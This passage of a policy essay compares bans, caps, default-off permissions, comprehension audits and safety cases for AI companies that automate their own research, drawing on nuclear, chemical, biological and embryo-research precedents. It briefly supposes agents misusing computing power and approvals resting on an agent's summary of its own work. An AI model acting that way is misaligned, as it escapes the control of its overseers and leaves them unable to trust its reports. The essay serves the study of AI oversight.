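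The best replies are that people can reverse small steps and that gradual change gives warning. A company that regrets letting agents choose experiments can give the job back to its researchers the next day. Anthropic's November delays show that a company can slow down after years of speeding up. But reversing a step gets harder with time, as researchers lose practice, new systems come to depend on agents, and rivals keep automating. One company can also reverse a delegation much more easily than a whole economy can.

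The second reply is weaker. Gradual change leaves time to notice it, and both Anthropic and METR did see the acceleration coming before it was certain. But Anthropic admits that it missed an earlier acceleration at the time, even though it has better data on itself than anyone else. A warning also helps only if someone has to act on it. The February decision shows how a company can reconsider its obligations as a threshold gets closer, for reasons that many thoughtful people find persuasive.

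### What this means for a ban or a cap

A ban with a vague boundary can weaken over time, just as a cap can be raised, and the change may be harder to notice. To raise a cap, legislators have to change a number in public. The 2024 red line requires "explicit human approval and assistance", and that wording can stay the same while the review behind an approval shrinks from a week of study to a click. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI's work without understanding it is meaningless. A gradual change in what counts as compliance is also much harder to notice than an open exception, which weakens the case that a ban is naturally more stable than a cap.

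Precise wording isn't enough, since Anthropic's numerical threshold changed too. The company wrote the rule, judged whether it had reached the threshold and could change the consequences. A law should separate these roles and fix the consequences well before any company gets close to the threshold. It should also require comparing current practice with a fixed starting point, not with the last change, as with small model updates under a waiting period. Permissions that expire would force a similar review of the changes' combined effect.

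Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to check whether human approval is still meaningful. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. Those people would have to thoroughly understand its design, its behaviour and how they produced it, but they wouldn't have to explain a model's inner workings, which nobody fully understands. If they failed, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release.

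The auditors' standard would not loosen just because a company had automated more work since the last audit. However, auditors could check only a sample, and an experiment can be dangerous even when someone understands it perfectly well. They would also have to decide how much understanding is enough, and they might come to expect less over the years. A regulator could detect such a decline more easily by keeping recordings of early audits and having new auditors regrade some of them.

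## How would checkpoints, default-off permissions and expiry dates work?

A checkpoint stops a company's work until someone decides whether it may continue. Regulators are often slow to decide, so the rule has to specify what happens in the meantime. Under a default-on rule, the company may go ahead unless the regulator objects by a deadline. Under default-off authorization, the company may not go ahead until the regulator grants permission, and that permission lapses unless the regulator renews it.

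### Two defaults in drug regulation

American drug law uses both default-on and default-off permissions. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA orders a clinical hold, which delays or suspends the trial. But the company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes.

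Drug sales also used to be allowed by default. Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Blocking the drug under this rule depended on her persistence. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress required FDA approval before a new drug could be sold.

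The FDA has acknowledged that the 30-day rule for trials leaves its reviewers "little time to decide", and that a study may change significantly in direction or scope once it has begun. AI research changes direction even more easily. Agents may start by tuning one training method and a week later be working on something the company didn't mention in its filing.

Suppose companies ask to let agents run parts of post-training for three months without human approval of each change. They send the regulator 25 such requests a month, and its staff can examine ten. Under a default-on rule, the other 15 projects go ahead unexamined each month, and the regulator misses dangerous ones. A default-off rule makes them wait, so 90 are in the queue after six months. This holds up harmless projects and puts the regulator under growing pressure to approve requests quickly. The risk of missing a dangerous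 project is often tolerable for drug trials, because a trial exposes a limited number of volunteers and doctors can stop it. A fault that agents introduce into a frontier model could spread to its successors before anyone noticed, which favours default-off rules for the most autonomous work.

Amodei's proposal is closer to the rule for drug trials, since companies that had assessed the risks could proceed unless the government blocked them. American policy in June 2026 was weaker still, with an executive order that let companies give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. Six months later, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act proposed to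 require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. Under the bill, however, a company could still use an unreleased model for research without approval.

### One full cycle

The table gives a hypothetical default-off rule for AI research. It combines Amodei's triggers with the FDA's procedure for refusals.

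| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The company plans to train a new frontier model, use one internally or give its agents new powers, or an earlier permission is about to expire |
| Evidence | Risk assessments covering alignment, monitoring and security; outside test results; a list of what agents may do unsupervised; all serious incidents since the last review |
| Work meanwhile | Approved models continue with their existing powers; staff may use the new model only for safety tests |
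| Grant | Permission for a named version of the model, for listed tasks, up to a set amount of computing power |
| Lapse | After three months, or sooner if measured capability rises by more than a set amount |
| Refusal | The new work doesn't start, the regulator gives written reasons, and the company may correct the problems or appeal |

The trigger for new powers matters because a company could otherwise get approval for a closely supervised model and then remove the supervision.

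The FDA's detailed rules for halting drug trials are a reasonable model for the well-defined process Amodei wants, which would avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted by Lifland). According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the agency first tries to settle a problem by discussion, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. If it orders a hold, it must explain why in writing within 30 days. Once the company has replied to every objection, the FDA has another 30 days to review the reply, and the trial can't resume until the agency allows it. So a default-on system becomes default-off once the regulator has objected. The FDA can also order a hold because an application contains too little information to judge the risks, so a company gains nothing by filing a vague one.

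A refusal is more complicated when the work has already begun. When the FDA puts a drug trial on hold, doctors may not enrol new patients, and they normally take existing patients off the drug unless the FDA lets treatment continue for the patients' safety. An AI regulator could similarly bar agents from starting new experiments but let them finish a security repair that would be dangerous to abandon halfway. Inspectors would need the same audited computing records as for a waiting period to check that the company obeyed.

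Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal licence for a continuing activity stays in force past its expiry date until the agency decides on renewal, provided the holder applied in time. A default-off permission would therefore become default-on at its first renewal, and a slow regulator could extend it for months by doing nothing. To prevent this, Congress would have to write an exception into the law.

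### What makes approval meaningful

An approval does little if the person giving it can't tell what the agents will do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts in April 2025, recommends four safeguards that supply much of what an approver would need:

- Developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models.
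- They can detect agents that seriously misuse computing power.
- They quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research.
- They can prevent outsiders, employees and the models themselves from stealing critical software.

The first safeguard gives the approver reliable information. Developers should not use AI to assess the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust that AI, which would rule out an approval based on an agent's summary of its own work. The second lets the developer check that agents stay within the permission. The third lets the regulator learn of dangers that appear between reviews. The fourth is less directly about approval, but it matters because limiting how one company uses a model does little once someone else has a copy.

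Developers should have the first two safeguards in place by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. The workshop defined this as the point when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By its staff's estimates, Anthropic passed that point in March 2026. If AI makes staff four times as productive, giving it up would cut their output by three quarters, while losing half the staff would cut it by about half. Even if the staff overestimated the gain, anything more than a doubling would meet the definition.

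The other two safeguards are due later, when agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities (for example, within a year) with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power used to train a frontier model. The workshop participants intended both thresholds to aid discussion, not to trigger action automatically. They estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that started in April 2025 might not be ready until after April 2027.

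### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, which would turn checkpoints into examinations. The process has six stages: training the auditors, monitoring research, choosing what to audit, holding the audit, responding to the result, and using the results to improve research and auditing.

The auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a new dataset, without telling the staff responsible for it. Hundreds of AI agents may have worked on a single contribution. The auditors study the records, then summon the staff at short notice so they can't learn the material beforehand. The questioning lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display files but not to answer. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person present has to give an adequate answer. Staff need to know the design, the code and the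 research process in more detail than the findings. The auditors look for evidence that staff already understood the work when they approved it.

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Pass | Work continues, perhaps with optional advice |
| Conditional pass | Staff must fill a less critical gap by a deadline |
| Failure | The company pauses releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until it has fixed the problem |
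| Unable to assess, for example because staff missed the meeting | The same limits as a failure, until the meeting takes place |

Restrictions stay in force during an appeal, so a company can't delay them by appealing. Failing an audit should not damage anyone's career, since staff who feared punishment would hide what they didn't know.

The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If staff don't adequately understand a share *f* of contributions, *n* random audits will find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If the failure rate is 25 percent, 17 audits per quarter have a 99 percent chance of finding a failure. At a rate of 5 percent, that chance falls to about 58 percent, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99 percent. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but can easily miss the one badly understood experiment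 that might do serious damage. Auditors can improve their chances by looking for warning signs, such as code that nobody commented on.

Nuclear operators and pilots take similar examinations, but they work with machines whose principles engineers understand well. AI researchers could pass an audit and still be unable to explain why a model behaves as it does. A company that passes has therefore shown that it knows what it built, but it still needs other evidence that the result is safe.

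Making the audits a condition for renewing a permission would also limit speed, since a company could automate research only as fast as its staff could follow the work. This would probably restrict current practice. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, wrote that the company was on the third step of his scale of AI adoption and moving towards the fourth. People intervene only in exceptional cases on the third step, and Claude starts most of the agents itself on the fourth. Neither step requires anyone to show that they understand the results.

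### Safety cases as the condition

A regulator could instead grant permission if a company's safety case showed that the risk was below a set maximum. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed this in August 2026. Their example is an existential risk of less than 1 percent a month.

That ceiling of 1 percent a month would allow a risk of about 11 percent a year (1 − 0.99¹²). If five companies each ran that risk independently, the combined risk would be about 45 percent a year. To keep the combined risk below 1 percent a year, the government would have to hold each company to less than 0.02 percent a month, and nobody can measure such risks that precisely.

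A risk ceiling rewards companies for anything that makes AI safer. A company might accept training methods that were ten times less efficient if the resulting models were much easier to control. A compute cap would give it no reason to do so. Under a risk ceiling, the company could also move faster when it had good evidence of safety, and then use the stronger models for safety research. Lifland and colleagues considered this the ideal system if a government ran it well. They also warned that it needed more preparation than their other options and that, because risk estimates are subjective, an incompetent or malicious government could do more harm with it.

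By the end of November, the same group was arguing against relying on safety cases for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. A company can also do harm without deploying a dangerous model, such as by developing a training method that a foreign government then steals. And a promise to stop later is less persuasive to rivals than stopping now.

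Those objections apply mainly to safety cases that cover only deployment. A checkpoint before training, with security as part of the evidence, would answer some of them. Westover's other main argument is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. This is harder to answer. If it is right, an honest regulator under a default-off rule would have to refuse every such model, and the licence would work as a ban. Westover expects commercial pressure to lead assessors to accept weak arguments instead, so that companies continue as before with official approval.

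Westover would start with limits that don't depend on a judgment about safety, such as a six-month wait before a new model may be used in AI research, or a cut in that research's computing power to a tenth of its late-2026 level or to zero. Meanwhile, researchers would develop better ways to assess risk. This seems the right order, since a regulator can already check a model's age or count chips. Lifland supports Amodei's proposal for a power to block dangerous models, despite its many problems, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

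### How often to review

The evidence behind a permission can become outdated as AI capability grows. If capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table compares doubling times of four and seven months. IFP gives seven months as the doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

| Time between reviews | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
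|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

A model that could work alone for two hours at one annual review might manage 16 hours by the next. That eightfold rise wouldn't make it eight times as dangerous, but the first review would provide little evidence of how it behaves on such long tasks. A draft bill from June 2026 would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company xAI every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). At the faster rate, the length of task a model could complete alone would nearly triple between audits.

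The regulator's review time also adds to the age of the evidence. If the regulator takes a month to review a company's test results and then grants permission for three months, the results are four months old when the permission ends. At the faster rate, capability has doubled by then.

More frequent reviews would keep the evidence fresher, but if each review took a month, a monthly cycle would leave no break between them, and tired reviewers would probably begin to skim. Quarterly reviews are a reasonable compromise at either rate, but they would be too infrequent if progress sped up. With a doubling time of two months, capability would again nearly triple between reviews. The permission in the hypothetical cycle therefore also lapses when measured capability rises by a set amount. The measurements are unreliable, but a false alarm here would only bring a review forward.

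### When permissions and restrictions expire

A sunset clause can end either a permission to use agents or a restriction on them. When a permission expires, the agents stop and the company has to argue for starting them again. When a restriction expires, the agents may do more, and its supporters have to win a new vote to restore it.

The June draft bill had a sunset of the second kind, though it restricted state governments. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By the time the states regained their powers, capability would have grown about 35-fold at the slower rate and 512-fold at the faster one.

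American surveillance law shows how renewing expiring powers can become routine. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the government 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. Congress kept extending one of the other two, which the government was secretly using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. It ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it, and let the power itself lapse in 2020. Congress created Section 702, a separate power to collect foreigners' communications, in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 a proposal to require warrants to search the collected data for information about Americans failed in the House on a tied vote, and the renewal widened the range of companies that had to cooperate.

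A restriction with an expiry date can end even while many politicians still support it. This happened in 2004 to the ten-year ban on many semi-automatic rifles that Congress had passed in 1994.

These are only a few prominent laws, and gun and surveillance politics are unusual in some ways. Still, the phone records example shows that an expiry date does little if the people voting on renewal don't know how a power is being used. AI companies would have a similar advantage, since they hold most of the evidence and can point to what would be lost by interrupting their work. An automatic expiry date is therefore safer for permissions than for restrictions. A restriction could instead have scheduled reviews and remain in force until the regulator found that the conditions for lifting it had been met.

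To keep renewals from becoming routine, the regulator could publish how often it refuses them and assign each renewal to different reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues also want to rotate their auditors. The law could also require a full new application every year, with shorter updates in between, so that reviewers would have to reassess everything the agents were doing from scratch.

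## What do arms control and biotechnology show about bans and thresholds?

Governments and scientists have tried bans, thresholds, pauses and case-by-case reviews on other dangerous technologies. The closest precedents for AI are the treaties on nuclear tests, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the rules for risky biology experiments. Some of these limits held for decades, but one government negotiated a ban while secretly expanding the work to be banned.

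### Moving nuclear tests underground

In the 1950s, nuclear tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout around the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain discussed a ban on all tests, but they could not agree on how to check for underground ones. In 1963 they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

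Other countries could detect the fallout from an atmospheric test, so cheating on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would have been obvious. A yearbook table, *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, lists no atmospheric test by the United States, the Soviet Union or the United Kingdom after 1963. France and China, which didn't sign the treaty, carried out another 69 between them, the last by China in 1980.

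The treaty reduced fallout but not testing. From 1964 onwards, the three countries carried out about 1,200 underground tests, roughly twice as many tests as they had conducted before then. The treaty also forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris across a border, and some American and Soviet tests violated this rule. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments tacitly agreed not to publicize these leaks, partly to avoid public criticism of testing.

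The three countries had informally stopped testing in November 1958, after a rush that helped raise the world total from 55 tests in 1957 to 116 in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and carried out 59 tests in four months. The world total for 1962 was 178, the highest of any year. This surge looks like the rapid catch-up that Karnofsky feared would follow a temporary ban on AI training. However, Cold War tension also explains part of it, and the number of tests doesn't measure how fast the weapons improved.

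### The 150-kiloton threshold

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the explosive energy of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the United States chose this limit. The head of its arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight, his secretary of state learned that the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150, and raised the offer before the Soviets had answered. Foreign seismic stations could easily have monitored any of the three limits. The United States most likely chose 150 because it would interfere least with American weapons.

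The limit also took almost two years to come into effect. In the meantime, both countries could test new warheads, and the American ones had yields two to seven times the limit. The director of a US weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had provided enough data for the country's next generation of strategic weapons. Over the following 14 years, the United States carried out about 220 more tests and the Soviet Union about 278.

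For much of that time, American officials accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit. To estimate a yield *q* in kilotons, analysts measured the magnitude *M* of the seismic waves and used a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction.

The constants *A* and *B* came largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The cold rock under the main Soviet site transmits it well, so a Soviet test looked bigger than a Nevada test of the same yield. American scientists had seen in 1965 how large this error could be, when the Nevada formula put an 80-kiloton test in Alaska at 300 kilotons.

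In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well over the limit. A year later, its scientific reviewers agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but they made the correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 the US government repeatedly alleged "likely" violations. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blames the allegations on a failure to account properly for geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues instead that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that most of the suspicious tests came from a single site.

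The evidence favours the geologists. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons. About as many American tests did too when analysts measured them the same way. Random error would produce this pattern if both countries often tested close to the limit. Van der Vink directed that study, so his later paper does not independently support it. But Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed American warheads, was among the first to analyse the Soviet tests statistically, and such analyses found the tests consistent with compliance.

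At the time, officials described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A cheater couldn't choose whether the error made a test look larger or smaller. On those figures, a 200-kiloton test had about one chance in five of measuring 150 or less, and five such tests had about one chance in 2,500 of all doing so. Imprecise measurements can therefore expose repeated cheating even if they miss a single violation. Combining three independent methods would have reduced the factor from 2 to about 1.5, but removing the bias required tests of known yield at the Soviet site.

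In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test on its territory. The on-site method that the Reagan administration preferred put the yield of the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have made the United States the violator. Distant Soviet seismic stations, which American officials had dismissed as unreliable, put it at 140. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with bringing about the treaty's ratification in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed. Van der Vink and Paine argue that measurement was never the main obstacle. Opponents of a complete test ban saw the threshold as a first step towards one, and used the uncertainty about measurement to delay the threshold treaty.

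### The comprehensive ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), 188 states have signed it. But it can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them haven't, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Even so, the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists only ten tests since the treaty opened for signature: two by India, two by Pakistan and six by North Korea. None of the three had signed it. The treaty is probably only part of the reason for the low number, because the Soviet Union had already stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Both had data from hundreds of earlier tests, so they lost less from a ban than a newcomer would have.

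A ban on all nuclear tests still leaves a practical threshold, the smallest explosion that anyone can identify. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. The CTBTO (2026), which runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, replied that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not determine their cause. Inspectors could visit the site only if the treaty were in force.

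Such doubts can endanger a ban even if nobody is cheating. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both deny. In September 2026, the US nuclear security agency set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

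### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and possession of germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. An earlier British draft also banned research and called for on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to the congressional testimony *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Cross (2021) writes that American officials had not expected the Soviets to accept inspections, and that the US negotiator called the convention a "gentleman's agreement".

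The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, just as the Soviet Union and the United States were settling the text of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1973 it set up a civilian drug and vaccine company as cover for the programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* reports that the company had about forty facilities. The same organization's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest ever.

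Outsiders had clues about the Soviet biological weapons programme but no way to follow them up. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the plant. Much better evidence came from scientists who defected after 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, one of the defectors, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system, partly to protect its companies' secrets. The convention still has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

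The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, starts with a similar ban. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Negotiators then added three lists of chemicals, with stricter rules for those that have fewer peaceful uses. A country may hold at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest list, which includes nerve agents. The loosest list includes phosgene, a poison gas that factories also use to make plastics. A plant must declare its production if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than 200.

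By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria used the nerve agent sarin after joining in 2013, and in 2018 attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former Russian spy in England. As late as July 2026, Britain responded by imposing sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Members can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

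The ban by purpose and the lists each cover what the other misses. Novichok was on none of the lists in 2018, but using it as a weapon was still illegal, and members added it to the strictest list the following year. The lists let inspectors do their routine work by checking substances and quantities, without having to prove intent. The chemical ban has done better than the biological one partly because of inspections, but also because the Cold War was over by the time it took effect and biological weapons are easier to hide.

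### Pauses and limits in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone two kinds of experiments using the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. One could have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have inserted DNA from animal viruses. Scientists appear to have complied, although nobody enforced the request. Seven months later, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with graded limits. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

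The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into rules in 1976 and began relaxing them two years later as the evidence became more reassuring. Competition led to a violation in 1977, when a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier for the DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

Asilomar shows that scientists can pause their work for a few months and then resume it under graduated limits. But the harms they feared never appeared, so it doesn't show that they would hold back for long from work that was both valuable and dangerous.

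The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is a bright-line prohibition. A British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended it in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. At about 14 days, the first sign of the body's axis appears and an embryo can no longer split into twins. Committee members disagreed about the moral status of embryos, but a limit counted in days is easy to check. British laboratories also need a licence and undergo inspections.

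The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab was easy to keep while nobody could grow one for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket prohibition on going further and recommended case-by-case review where the law and public opinion allowed it. In 2024 the British regulator proposed a 28-day limit, which only Parliament can adopt. Researchers have also learned to make structures from stem cells that resemble embryos but aren't covered by the limit.

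American policy on making pathogens more dangerous has moved back and forth between pauses and reviews. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered a bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014 the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. The pause halted about 20 projects, roughly half of which later received exemptions. In 2017 officials replaced it with a review of each project reasonably expected to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

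Reviewers received only three projects in the first five years because they saw only what the funding agency chose to refer to them. The agency decided that a grant that funded coronavirus research in Wuhan didn't need the special review, and instead required the grantee, EcoHealth Alliance, to report any altered virus that grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH later said that EcoHealth had not reported such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The threshold was clear, but the government depended on the grantee to report crossing it.

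A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for the most dangerous work in the meantime. The September deadline passed without a new policy. The pause and the reviews applied to federally funded research, so a private company paying for its own experiments could largely ignore them.

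| Case | Ban or limit | How others could check | Did it hold? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | No tests except underground | Fallout | Yes among the first three signatories, apart from some leaks | Easy to check, and weapons work could continue underground |
| 1974 threshold | 150 kilotons | Seismic waves, later on-site measurement | Probably | It cost both sides little |
| 1996 test ban | No nuclear explosions | Worldwide monitoring, but no inspections yet | No confirmed test by a signatory | The main powers had already stopped |
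| Biological weapons | Ban by purpose | Intelligence and defectors | No, the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale | No inspections |
| Chemical weapons | Ban by purpose, with lists and quantity limits | Declarations and inspections | Mostly, with serious violations by a few states | Industry could be inspected without losing its products |
| Joining DNA | Moratorium, then graded containment | Funding rules and local committees | Mostly | Scientists wrote the rules, and the harms didn't appear |
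| Embryo research | 14 days | Licences and records in countries such as Britain | Yes in British law, but scientific guidelines changed | Until 2016 nobody could get near it |
| Dangerous pathogens | Funding pause, then case-by-case review | Reports from funded researchers | Unclear | Few projects reached the reviewers |

### Which lessons carry over to AI

In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies lead its development, software is much harder to inspect than missiles, and progress is too fast for long negotiations. They still wanted the United States and China to start talking. These differences weaken some lessons from the precedents more than others.

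The best-supported lesson is that the ability to detect violations matters more than how much a rule forbids. The Soviet Union kept its nuclear tests out of the atmosphere, where other countries would have detected them, but broke a much broader ban on biological weapons that nobody could check. An AI agent working on a better training method produces no signal comparable to fallout or a seismic wave, so a ban on self-improvement would be hard to verify, like the ban on biological weapons. But frontier research needs enormous numbers of chips. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking how countries use these chips could be about as manageable as nuclear verification has been. That supports auditing computing power, but audits wouldn't solve the problem of determining a given experiment's purpose.

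*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why that problem is hard. If peaceful and military uses look alike, inspectors need to see a great deal. If the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, they will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI research has both problems. A chemical inspector can test a sample for nerve agent, but a sample of code may be equally useful for safety and for capabilities. This is a reason to use measurable quantities to decide where inspectors look, as the chemical convention does, even if the law also forbids a purpose.

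Countries and companies also tend to keep limits that interfere little with their work. The nuclear powers could go on designing weapons after the 1963 and 1974 treaties, and chemical companies could go on selling nearly everything they made. An AI ban would stop the work that companies expect to profit from. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should settle the rules for a new technology early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. On that view, it is already too late for an AI version of Asilomar. Companies might accept a short wait between model generations, as Anthropic has, but none of these cases shows that they would accept a cap that stopped most of their capability research.

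Partial bans shift activity to whatever remains legal, and advance notice causes a rush before the limit takes effect. A company facing a limit on large training runs could move its effort into post-training, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests came with two years' notice, which would be long enough for several generations of AI models. Legislators could reduce the rush by measuring a company's later computing use against a baseline from before the law was proposed, but inspectors would still need time to set up their records.

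The precedents also weaken the argument that only zero is a stable limit. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests and the 14-day limit on embryo research both lasted for decades, although other numbers could have been chosen. This is only moderately encouraging, because both limits were under little pressure. More accurate missiles made very large warheads less useful, and for most of the 14-day limit's history no embryologist could keep an embryo alive long enough to reach it. A cap on AI research would be under pressure from the start. It would also need a quantity that both sides could measure in the same way. Computing power comes close to meeting this requirement, but a capability index does not, because there is no reference test that could settle a dispute about it, as an explosion of known yield can for nuclear tests.

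Speed is the most serious difference. The listing of Novichok took effect 27 months after the 2018 attack in England. If AI capability doubled every seven months, it would grow about 15-fold in that time, and if it doubled every four months, more than 100-fold. An AI treaty or law would therefore need to let a regulator tighten limits without new ratification, much as the NIH could revise its DNA rules without waiting for Congress. The regulator could also use this power to loosen limits, so it would be safer to make loosening harder than tightening.

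Monitoring can start before governments agree on a strict limit. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment outlined a treaty that would first ban nuclear tests above 10 kilotons, a limit that existing methods could verify. Governments would meanwhile install a network sensitive enough to verify a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons, then lower the threshold as they gained experience. They never adopted that plan, but the monitoring network for the comprehensive test ban has worked for years even though that treaty is not in force, and the Arms Control Association considers the network more effective than its designers expected. Governments could do the same with AI by requiring detailed records of computing use under a loose cap, so that they could tighten the cap quickly if they had to.

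## How do beliefs about takeoff speed decide the choice?

Whether a regulator could tighten a cap in time depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capability rises once AI does most AI research. The usual view is that a fast takeoff calls for a ban and a slow one for graduated limits. This is partly right, but speed also affects how likely either kind of rule is to work.

### A reproduction number for AI research

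Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. When AI helps with research, progress speeds up by itself only if each gain adds enough research ability to more than offset the added difficulty of the problems that remain.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses this balance as a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease:

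*R* = χ*a*/σ

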